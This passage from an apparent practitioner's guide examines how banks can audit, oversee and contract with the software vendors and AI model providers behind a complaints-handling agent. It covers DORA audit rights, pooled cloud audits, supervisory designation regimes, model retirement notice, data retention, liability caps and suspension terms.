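| Who can access our data, and has an auditor checked? | SOC 2 Type 2 report, under a confidentiality agreement | The software company's written summary of the provider's report |
| Does the report cover the model provider? | No, the software company has carved it out | The provider's own report, or a trial without real customer data |
| Which model and version does the product use? | The provider's name, and sometimes the version | A refusal to give the agent any authority until the vendor answers |
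| What data did the developer train the model on? | A general public summary | Tests for the specific fault you fear, such as bias against poor English |
| How often does the agent get cases like ours wrong? | General benchmark scores, or another customer's success story | Your own closed cases, judged by your own staff |
| Could the model have seen the test questions before? | No answer | Private cases that have never been online |
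| Is the model on the cloud platform identical to the provider's own? | An assurance, rarely with evidence | The same cases run through both services |
| May we see the AI Act documentation? | Yes, if you are building a system on the model | The software company's confirmation that it has the documents, with a summary of the limitations |
| Who has evaluated the model from outside, and what couldn't they publish? | A published conclusion, with some evidence withheld | Tighter limits on what the agent may do without approval |
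| Will the supplier still exist in two years? | Public accounts if listed, and often only reassurance if private | A credit report, and a fallback you have tested |
| What did you find when you last changed models? | A statement that the company tests carefully | Your own test, repeated at each change |

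## Audit rights and inspection by regulators

After signing a contract, a bank may want to check that a supplier is keeping its promises. Suppose the software company behind the complaints agent promises to delete each complaint 30 days after the agent closes it. The bank could send its own auditors, if the contract allows it. It could rely on evidence that the supplier shares with many customers, such as a SOC 2 report, or join a pooled audit, in which several customers audit one supplier together. A public authority might also inspect the supplier.

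A bank that conducts its own audit can ask exactly the questions it cares about, but the audit is expensive and the supplier has to agree to it. Shared evidence is much cheaper, but someone else has usually chosen the questions. A regulator can compel a supplier to answer, but the bank may see little of what the regulator finds.

### The right to audit in the US guidance

In their 2023 guidance, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC write that a contract generally provides for "periodic, independent audits of the third party and its relevant subcontractors", in line with the risk and complexity of the relationship. They suggest that the contract specify which audit reports, such as SOC reports, the bank will receive and how often. The contract may also reserve the bank's right to conduct its own audits of the supplier or hire someone to do so. The agencies recommend that relevant contracts state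 that regulators can examine the supplier's work.

A US bank that receives a SOC 2 report every year but has no right to visit could therefore be following the guidance, if the risk is modest. The reference to subcontractors is harder to satisfy, because the model provider is surely a relevant subcontractor of the example bank's software company, and that company's SOC 2 report probably excludes it.

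The 2026 proposal would presumably remove the passage, along with the rest of the list of contract terms. According to Morrison Foerster, the agencies would instead acknowledge that banks can manage third-party risk through a joint venture or consortium, or use the work of outside auditors, consultants and law firms.

### Unrestricted access under DORA

DORA is much stricter when the service supports a critical or important function. Under Article 30(3)(e), the contract must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations, and no other contract term or company policy may limit these rights in practice. The supplier must cooperate fully with on-site inspections, and the contract must cover their scope, procedure and frequency.

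The article lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers. This matters for a model provider because it runs many companies' requests through the same servers, so an auditor who browsed the logs could end up reading another bank's complaints. The parties might agree that the provider's staff will search the logs while the auditor watches, or that an independent firm will test the controls that keep customers' data apart. A provider can't simply send a SOC 2 report instead, because both parties have to agree on the alternative.

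DORA doesn't specify who pays for audits. A supplier can reasonably charge for its staff's time, but a fee high enough to deter every audit would arguably limit the bank's audit rights. Agreeing on a daily rate in the contract would be sensible.

Article 28(6) requires the bank to decide in advance, based on risk, how often to audit and which areas to cover. If the service is technically complex, the bank must also verify that the auditors have the right skills. Few internal audit departments have anyone who can judge how a developer tested a language model, though most can check whether a company revokes a former employee's password.

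A bank can save effort by using certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides, but a supplementary regulation, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773, forbids it from relying on these alone over time. The bank may use them only if the reports cover the systems and key controls it has identified and the auditors have tested whether those controls work in practice. To use them, the bank must also assess each report thoroughly, check that it is not out of date, and have contractual rights to ask for a wider scope and to carry out individual and pooled audits at its own discretion.

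The regulation doesn't define "over time". A bank could probably defend relying on reports for the first year or two of a contract, but it would have a much weaker case after five years without an audit. The example bank also has a more immediate problem if it has identified the model provider's servers as a key system, because the software company's SOC 2 report leaves those servers out and so doesn't meet the conditions.

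Under DORA, a microenterprise (a financial firm with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million) can agree to delegate its audit rights to an independent party appointed by the supplier. The firm must still be able to ask that party for information at any time.

### How banks won audit rights from the cloud companies

Model providers may reply that they can't let every customer inspect their systems. Cloud companies once made much the same objection, since a data center that admitted thousands of customers' auditors would be less secure for every customer. They nevertheless agreed to inspections, at least by banks.

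Regulation was a large part of the reason that the big cloud suppliers wrote special contract addenda for financial firms. In December 2017 the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued recommendations on cloud outsourcing, which took effect in July 2018. These told banks to secure full access to a cloud supplier's premises and unrestricted rights to audit it, though banks could use pooled audits and certificates to do so. A supplier that refused these terms would have shut itself out of the whole EU banking market. The EBA's 2019 outsourcing guidelines added a warning against relying solely on certificates over time, which has since become law.

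Several dozen European banks, insurers and other financial firms also audit cloud companies together through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which the exchange operator Deutsche Börse started in 2017. The group audited Microsoft first and later Google Cloud and AWS. The pandemic forced it to audit Google remotely in 2020, which suggests that auditors can do much of the work without visiting a data center.

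Pooled audits save both banks and suppliers a great deal of time. If 30 banks each sent four auditors to the same supplier for two weeks, the banks would spend 1,200 working days in total and the supplier would host 60 weeks of visits. A pooled team of 12 auditors working for six weeks would spend 360 days, or 12 per bank, and could include specialists that few of the banks would hire alone.

Pooled audits gave banks a practical way to use their audit rights, but the approach has limits. Most members of the group are large institutions, and the public learns little more than that an audit took place. Each member still has to check that the audit covered the services it uses. The audits also cover only security and resilience, much as SOC 2 audits do.

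No pooled audit of OpenAI or Anthropic as model developers seems to be public yet. Banks could propose one with a modest scope. The auditors might check whether a version name always refers to the same weights, which employees can read customers' prompts, and whether the provider deletes those prompts on time. They could also examine how the provider tests a new version before release, even if the provider didn't let them keep copies of the results.

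Banks can share their own tests without getting audit rights from the provider. If 20 banks each contributed 200 old complaints with personal details removed, they would have 4,000 test cases. If a model made no serious errors on them, the banks could be 95% confident that its true error rate was under 0.1%, compared with under 1.5% using one bank's 200 cases. The pooled cases would reveal general weaknesses, but each bank would still have to test the model on its own refund policy.

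The FDIC's planned standards body could do something similar for US banks. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) calls it the Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization, a proposed name, and describes a certification program called Risk-Assessed, Manageable Partnerships, which is meant to spare suppliers from answering similar questions for many banks. *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reports that the checks would be voluntary and that discussions were still at an early stage in August. For AI suppliers, certifiers would need to examine how a company manages model changes, as well as its finances and security.

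### What providers' published terms allow

The standard commercial terms of OpenAI and Anthropic give customers no general right to inspect either company. A small customer's audit rights usually come from data protection terms. Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections". Complaints contain a lot of personal data, so the requirement covers much of what the example bank sends to a model.

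The table gives the companies' terms as of 2025. Companies often revise such terms, so a buyer should read the current version and keep a copy.

| Company | Evidence for every customer | When a customer may go further | Who pays for that | Terms for financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | Audits by outside firms at least once a year, at AWS's expense | By default, the customer instructs AWS to carry out its usual audits; it can ask in writing to change this | Public terms set no price | An addendum for eligible customers |
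| Google Cloud | Audit reports and certificates | If privacy law requires it; the parties agree on dates, scope and duration | Google may charge its reasonable costs | An addendum, with public guides matching its terms to DORA |
| Microsoft | Audits by outside firms at least once a year, at Microsoft's expense | If the reports can't reasonably meet the customer's legal needs; the parties agree on scope, timing and evidence | The customer, including for Microsoft's time | An addendum for eligible customers |
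| OpenAI and Anthropic | SOC 2 reports and certificates, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Broadly, if data protection law requires it and the reports aren't enough | Usually the customer | No equivalent addendum seems to be among the standard online terms |

Addenda for financial firms contain the rights that DORA requires, including access for a bank's supervisor. The cloud companies describe these addenda in public, but a bank usually has to ask for the full text. Large banks' negotiated contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell what OpenAI or Anthropic has conceded to any of them. A bank should ask the sales team for a DORA or financial services addendum before it spends months testing the product. It should then compare the text with Article 30 line by line, because an addendum with "DORA" in its title may still not grant "unrestricted" access.

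None of the five companies' public terms gives customers a right to inspect model weights, training data or unpublished safety tests. The audit rights cover security and the handling of customer data. A bank's auditors could learn little from the weights, but unpublished test results would be more useful.

A cloud company's audit terms also may not cover the model that the bank uses on the company's platform. AWS runs the Claude service on Bedrock, so an audit of AWS should cover the servers that process the bank's prompts, but it wouldn't cover how Anthropic trained and tested the model. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, Anthropic operates the model, so a bank with strong audit rights over Microsoft may have none over Anthropic. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, Anthropic is a subprocessor, and Microsoft is responsible for how Anthropic handles the data.

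A bank that uses one of Anthropic's "Covered Models" could also ask which Anthropic employees can read the prompts the company keeps, and whether an auditor has checked that nobody else can.

For the example bank, an audit of the software company would probably be more useful than one of the model provider. The software company writes the agent's instructions, chooses the model version and keeps the record of each refund. It is also small enough to need the bank's business. The bank could ask for one visit a year and another after any serious incident. It could also ask for records within a few days for any complaint it selects, including the model version that handled it. If a new version had caused 2,000 bad refunds in a month, those records would show when the problem began.

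An auditor could then pick 50 closed complaints at random and compare the software company's record with the bank's own. In an afternoon, the bank could find out whether the company's record lacks the model version or the instructions in force at the time, which would be an important gap. The bank would learn almost nothing about refunds from touring a data center.

A US bank with no EU customers can't cite the GDPR or DORA, but it can still ask for the same addendum.

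### Direct oversight in the EU

DORA allows EU authorities to examine the most important ICT suppliers directly. On November 18, 2025, the three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets published the first list of critical providers, which named 19 companies. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities started from firms' registers of information, then assessed each candidate with national supervisors. Candidates could contest the finding before the final decision.

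DORA sets four criteria for designating a supplier as critical. The authorities consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, and how important the firms that rely on it are. They also consider how far firms depend on the supplier for critical or important functions, including indirectly through subcontractors, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. A model provider with few banks as direct customers could therefore qualify if many banks' software vendors use its models.

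The 2025 list includes Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Accenture, Bloomberg and several telecommunications and data center companies. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral. Google and Amazon, which both develop foundation models, are listed through their cloud businesses. IBM, which develops the Granite models, is listed as the parent company.

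| Model provider | On the 2025 EU list? |
|---|---|
| Google | Through Google Cloud EMEA |
| Amazon | Through Amazon Web Services EMEA |
| Microsoft | Through Microsoft Ireland Operations |
| IBM | Yes, as the parent company |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral | No |

The list is based on registers from spring 2025, when far fewer banks had given AI agents important work, so it probably understates how much the financial sector now relies on model providers. The authorities have to update it every year, so a bank should check for a late-2026 version before relying on these names. A supplier that is not on the list can ask to be designated, which might be worthwhile for a model provider that wants to sell more to European banks, although it would have to pay oversight fees.

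One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each critical provider and can demand documents, open investigations and inspect premises. It assesses how the provider manages risk, including incident reporting, subcontracting and security, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* explains. The law firm suggests that reviewing subcontracting could bring closer scrutiny of suppliers further down the chain. If so, Microsoft's overseer could ask how Microsoft supervises the AI companies whose models it uses in its products.

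If a critical provider withholds information or blocks an inspection, the Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A provider with annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it would pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. That is roughly half a percent of its annual turnover, which a very large company could absorb.

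The penalty doesn't apply to a provider that cooperates but declines to follow the overseer's recommendations. The provider has 60 days to say whether it will follow them or explain why not, and the overseer can make a refusal public. Bank supervisors then warn the banks about the risks. As a last resort, they can order banks to suspend the service or end the contract. This would hurt the banks as well as the provider, so supervisors will probably be reluctant to do it when thousands of firms use the service.

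Designation means that an overseer with legal powers checks the supplier, but Morgan Lewis expects that suppliers may argue that this oversight should be enough to reassure their customers. A bank still needs its own audit clause, because Article 30 requires one and the overseer doesn't examine how the supplier serves any one bank.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to judge whether its developer complies when documents are not enough. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This goes further than anything in the providers' customer terms, but a bank can't order such an evaluation. Article 89 lets downstream providers complain to the AI Office, so the example bank's software company could do so if a model developer refused to supply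 the required documentation.

### The UK regime

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury usually does this on the regulators' advice. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then supervise the supplier under rules that took effect on January 1, 2025.

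These rules bind the supplier directly, which is their main appeal to its customers. The supplier must manage risks from its own supply chain, control changes to its systems, test its ability to cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to regulators and affected firms. A model provider under these rules would have to show regulators how it handles changes, and few banks can get much of that information themselves. The supplier may not present its designation as a regulator's endorsement.

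UK regulators can demand information and commission an expert review. If a supplier breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly and restrict or ban its services to financial firms. They cannot impose a daily penalty like DORA's, which leaves a large gap between public censure and a ban.

The regime had little practical effect in its first year. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinizes financial policy, pointed out that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate AI and cloud companies that the financial sector depends on. A UK bank should check whether the Treasury has since designated its supplier.

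### US examination of bank suppliers

US agencies have had a similar power for much longer. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when an outside company performs certain services for a bank, the work is "subject to regulation and examination" as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The covered services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and related work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Privacy vs. Bank Secrecy*. The Act also covers clerical work, which seems to include sorting and answering complaints. A bank has to notify its regulator of a covered service within 30 days of signing the contract or starting the service, whichever comes first. The example bank should ask its lawyers whether this requirement applies to the complaints agent.

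The agencies choose which suppliers to examine and don't publish a list. *Risk-Based Supervision*, an archived page from the handbook that federal examiners share, mentions core processors, electronic transfer networks, internet banking companies, security firms and data storage companies, and says others may be included. Cloud companies can also be examined. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. There is no public record of a similar examination of OpenAI or Anthropic, though one may have happened.

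The examiners' reports are confidential. The agencies share them with banks that already use the supplier, but a bank still choosing a supplier normally can't read them, although it has the most use for them. In *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025), the OCC looked for ways to help small banks. One idea was to share parts of the reports more widely, according to *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) by the law firm Covington. The OCC also raised the ideas of a searchable public database of banks' experiences with suppliers and a way to certify that a supplier's contract terms are fair. Covington expects debate over whether the OCC has the authority to pursue some of these ideas.

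Banks used the consultation to ask for tougher oversight. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026) reported that banks and financial technology companies, in comment letters, called core providers a "bottleneck" that makes it hard to switch supplier or add another company's product. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) also describes opaque pricing and exit fees.

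The agencies responded in September 2026 with a statement on supervising certain services that core providers supply to community banks. Campbell described it as a proposed rule, but the OCC lists it as an interagency statement, which is weaker. The agencies already had the power to examine these companies, so the statement matters mainly as a sign that they intend to use that power more. It came less than ten months after the OCC's request for information, which is quick for regulators. Banks that want similar attention for model providers could build the same sort of record, with specific examples of unanswered questions.

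Examiners could well question a core provider about a foundation model it builds into its account software. The Fed has also proposed a separate third-party risk guide for the traditional community banks it supervises and is taking comments until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Small banks that can't get answers from an AI supplier can raise the problem in their comments.

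| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the suppliers | Three EU supervisory authorities | The Treasury | The federal banking agencies |
| Is there a public list? | Yes, updated yearly | Each designation is public | No |
| Main powers | Documents, inspections, recommendations, daily penalties | Binding rules, expert reviews, censure, bans | Examination as if the bank did the work |
| What a customer bank learns | Risks that its supervisor passes on | Incident reports and some information on resilience | The examination report, if it is already a customer |
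| Standing of OpenAI and Anthropic | Not on the 2025 list | No suppliers named as of January 2026 | No public record of an examination |

All three systems focus on whether a supplier is secure and can keep working. Government institutes in the US and UK test models under voluntary agreements with developers, but mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### What three kinds of buyer can expect

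Access depends on the buyer's size, how it obtains the model and whether the law requires an audit clause. The table assumes that all three buyers use a commercial model for important work. The very large bank's column is the least certain because its contract would be confidential.

| | Small firm on click-through terms | Mid-sized bank buying through a cloud platform | Very large bank with a negotiated contract |
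|---|---|---|---|
| Its own audit of the model provider | Almost none beyond data protection law, and probably too expensive to use | Rights over the cloud company through its financial addendum; rights over the model provider only if that company also agrees | A written right, probably with notice, an agreed scope and a fee |
| Shared evidence | Certificates, public documents and perhaps a SOC 2 report | The cloud company's full set of reports, and possibly a place in a pooled audit | The same, plus meetings with the provider's security staff and some influence over a pooled audit's scope |
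| Access for its regulator | Usually no clause | Yes for the cloud company, under the addendum | Yes, for both companies if the bank insists |
| Inspection by authorities | None that it can see | EU oversight of the big cloud companies; US examination is possible | The same, and supervisors are more likely to listen to its complaints |
| Weights and training data | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Unpublished test results | No | Perhaps a summary | Perhaps a briefing or a supervised reading |
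| Best use of limited effort | Test the product and keep sensitive data out of it | Find out which company operates the model, then get that company's terms | Ask for records of model changes and a right to investigate after an incident |

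## Contract terms on changes, data, incidents, liability and suspension

An audit is only useful if the supplier has promised something specific. Model providers promise fairly little in their standard terms, though large buyers can negotiate more. The example bank has to negotiate with the software company, which has probably accepted the provider's standard terms and can't easily promise the bank more than the provider promises it.

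A negotiated clause also loses its value if another document overrides it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated November 13, prevail over the customer's signed agreement wherever the two conflict. OpenAI revises them often. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, recorded two changes in June and another in September. US federal buyers obtained better protection in an agreement published by the government reseller Carahsoft. Under it, later material changes to OpenAI's policies don't bind customers unless they agree, although using a new service counts as agreeing. A bank could reasonably ask for the same wording. If the provider refuses, the bank can save dated copies of all linked documents on the day it signs and assign someone to compare them with the live versions each month.

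### Notice of model changes

When a provider retires a model, the agent either stops working or moves to a successor that may decide complaints differently. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. An older copy of the page promised six months. Recent notice periods have been close to the minimum: Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 61 days, ending on November 30, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 has 60, ending on January 22, 2027. Anthropic's commercial terms don't list the page among the documents that make up the contract, so a customer on standard terms probably couldn't enforce even the 60 days.

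OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets longer notice periods. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down the original GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. It reserves the right to give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.

Intermediaries often set their own dates. The table includes the cloud platforms of Microsoft, Amazon and a smaller host, DigitalOcean, which describes its terms in its *Model Support Policy*.

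| How the customer gets the model | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, directly | 60 days |
| OpenAI, directly | Six months; three months for specialized variants; possibly two weeks for previews |
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft (2025 terms) | 60 days, and no retirement in the first year after launch |
| Amazon Bedrock | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days, though this may differ for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |

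A customer who uses a model through another company's platform can lose access earlier than expected if they plan around the model developer's retirement date. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the removal of Claude Opus 4 from the company's data platform on May 1, more than six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. Other software companies leave customers to replace retired models themselves. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that workflows using either of two Claude models would fail after June 15 unless they chose a replacement.

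The example bank could ask the software company to pass on any retirement notice within five business days. If the provider gives 60 days, the bank would have about 53 left. If the software company has already chosen a successor, that is enough time to repeat the bank's 400-case test, which takes two complaint handlers a little under two weeks each. The bank could also ask to stay on the old version until its test is finished or the provider shuts the model down, whichever comes first.

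If the software company refuses, the bank can still ask it to choose a model with a late retirement date, which costs nothing. Anthropic publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each model, such as February 5, 2027 for Claude Opus 4.6 and September 22, 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date, but this is unlikely to be cheap.

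The contract should also specify the exact model version. A name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" identifies one dated snapshot, while a name ending in "latest" may later point to a newer one. Anthropic's recent names, such as "claude-opus-5-5", don't include a date, so the bank should get written confirmation that the model behind the name won't change.

The service around a model can change even when the model's version is fixed. In an October 2026 version of its programming interface, Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which controlled how random a model's answers were. Requests that still include it fail. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could store and run tests of a model, to close on November 30, 2026, with just under six months' notice. A bank that kept its only set of test complaints there had to move them. The contract's definition of "change" should therefore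 cover settings, instructions and tools as well as the model.

### Use, retention and location of customer data

Standard terms for business customers give fairly good protection against a provider training its models on their data, which is often buyers' biggest worry. Anthropic's commercial terms, dated June 17, 2025 according to ConductAtlas, bar it from training models on what customers send or receive. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement contains a similar promise, unless the customer explicitly agrees otherwise. The bank should therefore decide who may agree to this, since an administrator might accept a data-sharing offer without asking anyone. Staff who paste complaints into personal chatbot accounts get consumer terms, which may be quite different.

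It is harder for customers to control how long vendors keep their data. OpenAI's agreement requires the company to delete customer content within 30 days after the contract ends, unless the law requires otherwise, but lets it keep content it considers abusive. Anthropic destroys confidential information on request, apart from backups and anything it must keep by law. Some customers negotiate "zero retention", under which the provider doesn't store their prompts after answering them.

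Choosing a newer model can undo that arrangement. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customer data to study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and it acknowledged that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days except in cases such as safety investigations and legal requirements. If the example bank had promised customers that no AI company would store their complaints, a software company that switched the agent to Fable 5 would have broken that promise.

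The bank can ask the software company not to use any model with compulsory retention unless the bank approves in writing. It can also remove names and account numbers from complaints before they leave its systems, which limits the damage whatever the provider keeps. This misses some personal details, because customers put them in the middle of sentences.

The contracting company's address is a poor guide to where the data goes. Anthropic's EU customers contract with its Irish company under Irish law, and OpenAI's data processing addendum names an Irish company for most European customers (OpenAI, 2025), but the servers may be outside Ireland. A bank that needs EU processing should have the contract name the region and ask whether the commitment also covers stored logs and the support staff who can read them. The easiest way to get this is often a cloud platform that lets the customer choose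 the region, provided the bank turns off any feature that sends overflow traffic to other regions.

### Service levels and credits

Anthropic's standard terms provide its service "as is" and "as available", without promising that it will be uninterrupted or accurate. OpenAI's agreement adds a warranty that the services will materially match their documentation, but it doesn't guarantee that content will be accurate. Customers may misread "service credits" in OpenAI's terms, where the phrase means a balance the customer has paid for in advance. In most technology contracts, it means a discount the supplier owes after an outage.

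Cloud platforms and negotiated contracts are more likely to include an uptime target. A typical target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Before accepting one, the bank should check how the supplier measures uptime. The supplier may still count the service as available when it takes four minutes to answer each request, or when it rejects requests because too many customers are using it.

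For the complaints agent, the bank should ask for targets on response time and failed requests, and separate targets on the quality of the agent's decisions. To meet DORA's contract requirements, for example, it might propose a limit of five serious errors in 500 reviewed complaints. A right to leave without penalty after three months of missed targets is worth more than a larger service credit, because the credit is a fraction of a small bill.

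### Incident notice

If a model provider discovers that someone has stolen customers' prompts, the news has to pass through the software company before it reaches the bank. The bank then has reporting deadlines of its own:

| Rule | The bank's deadline |
|---|---|
| US banking agencies' incident rule | 36 hours after the bank determines that a serious computer-security incident has occurred |
| DORA | Initial report within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
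| GDPR | 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |

These deadlines depend on what the bank knows or has decided, so a slow supplier doesn't usually put the bank in breach. But if the provider and the software company each take two days to pass on the news, the stolen complaints will have been in someone else's hands for at least four days before the bank can warn its customers. The bank might then have to file a DORA report within hours while knowing almost nothing about what happened.

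The GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to report a breach "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in hours. US rules require a bank's service provider to report as soon as possible when an incident disrupts a service for four hours or more, but only if the Bank Service Company Act covers that service. It isn't clear that the Act covers renting out a model.

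The bank should ask for notice of an incident within 24 hours of discovery, even if the facts are incomplete, and for daily updates after that. It should also ask the software company to demand the same from its suppliers. If the provider won't agree, the software company can at least subscribe to the provider's security alerts and forward them immediately.

None of these rules clearly requires the provider to report a sudden fall in a model's accuracy, because it isn't a data breach. Anthropic's commercial terms don't require this either. The contract should therefore define an "incident" to include any fault that changes the agent's decisions. It should also require the software company to tell the bank when another customer reports an incident, without naming that customer.

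### Subcontractors

DORA gives an EU bank a say over material changes to the supply chain behind a critical or important function. Other buyers mostly rely on data protection law. Under the GDPR, a processor with general permission to use subcontractors must announce changes to them and let the customer object. Objecting often achieves little, because a provider with thousands of customers won't keep its old data center for one of them, and the customer's usual remedy is to leave.

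A vendor may be able to change owners without its customers' consent. Anthropic can transfer a customer's contract to a buyer of substantially all its business, but the customer needs Anthropic's consent to transfer the contract, even to a sister company. A bank that plans to merge should negotiate this restriction before it signs. The example bank should also ask the software company to give notice if it is sold, since a new owner might replace the model with its own.

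### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Both Anthropic and OpenAI limit their total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas found the same limit in the OpenAI agreement that took effect in January 2026. Anthropic exempts only its indemnities (promises to cover claims by outsiders) from the limit. OpenAI's May 2025 version also exempts gross negligence and willful misconduct. So if either vendor carelessly leaked the bank's complaints, the limit would apply, unless the vendor was OpenAI and its negligence was gross.

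The providers' indemnities cover claims that their service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, but not a customer's lawsuit against the bank because the agent rejected a valid fraud claim. Under OpenAI's agreement, whoever builds an application on its models must cover claims that outsiders bring against OpenAI over that application. In the bank's case, that builder would be the software company.

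OpenAI's service terms state that the customer is responsible for the actions of OpenAI's agent products, for suitable oversight of them and for transactions made on the customer's behalf. So under the published terms, OpenAI doesn't cover harm done by an agent's actions. That is defensible for a company that can't see the bank's refund rules, but it means any protection has to come from the software company.

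In the earlier example, a new model version grants 2,000 unjustified refunds in a month, averaging $60 each. To find them, the bank's staff also have to recheck all 8,000 refunds from that month, which takes ten minutes each at a cost of $45 an hour.

- Unjustified refunds: $120,000
- Rechecking, 1,333 hours: $60,000
- Total loss: $180,000

In this example, the bank pays the software company 50 cents a complaint, or $20,000 a month, and the software company pays the model provider 5 cents of that, or $2,000 a month.

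| Possible payment | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Service credit of 10% of the monthly fee | $2,000 | 1% |
| Software company's cap, three months into the contract | $60,000 | 33% |
| Software company's cap, after a full year | $240,000 | All of it |
| What the software company could recover from the model provider, after a full year | At most $24,000 | 13% |

The service credit would probably be zero, because the agent never went down. The caps are maximums, and the bank gets nothing unless it can show that the software company broke a promise. If the contract promises only uptime, there may be no breach. The software company would also have little claim against Anthropic, which disclaims any promise of accuracy. If nobody noticed the fault for three months, the loss would be $540,000, more than twice the larger cap.

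If the software company paid the bank $180,000 and recovered the full $24,000, it would lose $156,000, nearly eight months of the bank's fees. A small vendor may refuse that risk, or accept it and then be unable to pay, so the bank should ask for proof of insurance.

A buyer with some bargaining power can ask for:

- a minimum cap in dollars, so that the limit isn't tiny in the first months
- a separate, higher cap for data breaches, which large software buyers sometimes obtain
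- repayment of refunds that break the bank's written rules
- a statement that those refunds and the cost of finding them are direct losses, because the standard terms exclude indirect ones

For a bank that gets none of these, the best protection is a limit in its own payment system. Without the fault, the agent in this example would grant 6,000 refunds a month, or about $12,000 a day, and the fault adds $4,000 a day. If the bank required a person to handle any refund that took the daily total above $15,000, staff would probably notice something odd on the first day. This would protect the bank better than a stronger liability clause, which would at best return the money after a dispute. Under Anthropic's terms, disputes go to arbitration after up to 45 days of informal talks.

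### Suspension and termination

Anthropic's right to suspend service, described earlier, covers any part of the service, and one user's violation of the usage policy is enough to trigger it. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is narrower. If an account holder breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that account and acts itself only if the customer doesn't. If OpenAI suspends the whole customer because of a security emergency, it must try to keep the suspension as limited as it can.

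The difference matters for a complaints agent because customers write threats, insults and detailed descriptions of fraud, which an automated filter might mistake for misuse by the bank.

Anthropic can end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice, and its customers can do so at any time. OpenAI's agreement gives neither side the right to terminate without cause. It runs for the period on the order form, and any minimum spending commitment is normally non-cancellable. An OpenAI customer on a one-year order is therefore less likely to lose the service during the year, but also less able to leave early.

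Several real cases show how well these clauses protect customers:

Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that the US directive that led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 came three days after the model's public release. Anthropic couldn't limit the shutdown to foreign nationals because it couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). No negotiated clause could have kept the model running, because a contract can't require a company to break the law.

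A customer could still have bargained for a refund of prepaid fees, relief from its minimum spend and access to another model at the same price. It might be better for that model to come from a different provider, though that provider could face restrictions too. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

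In a future suspension, the provider might be able to separate users by nationality. The example bank's US parent might then keep the agent while its Irish subsidiary loses it, so the subsidiary needs its own fallback. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on access by nationality.

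In June 2025 the coding-tool company Windsurf said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of its direct capacity for Claude 3.x models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Anthropic's standard terms don't reserve any particular capacity for a customer, so it could make a cut like this without suspending or ending the contract. A bank that buys complaint-handling software built on a vendor's model can ask the software company for a minimum capacity, such as 200 complaints an hour, with 90 days' notice of any reduction. It should also ask whether the software company's product competes with the model provider's, because Anthropic's terms prohibit using its models to build a competing product.

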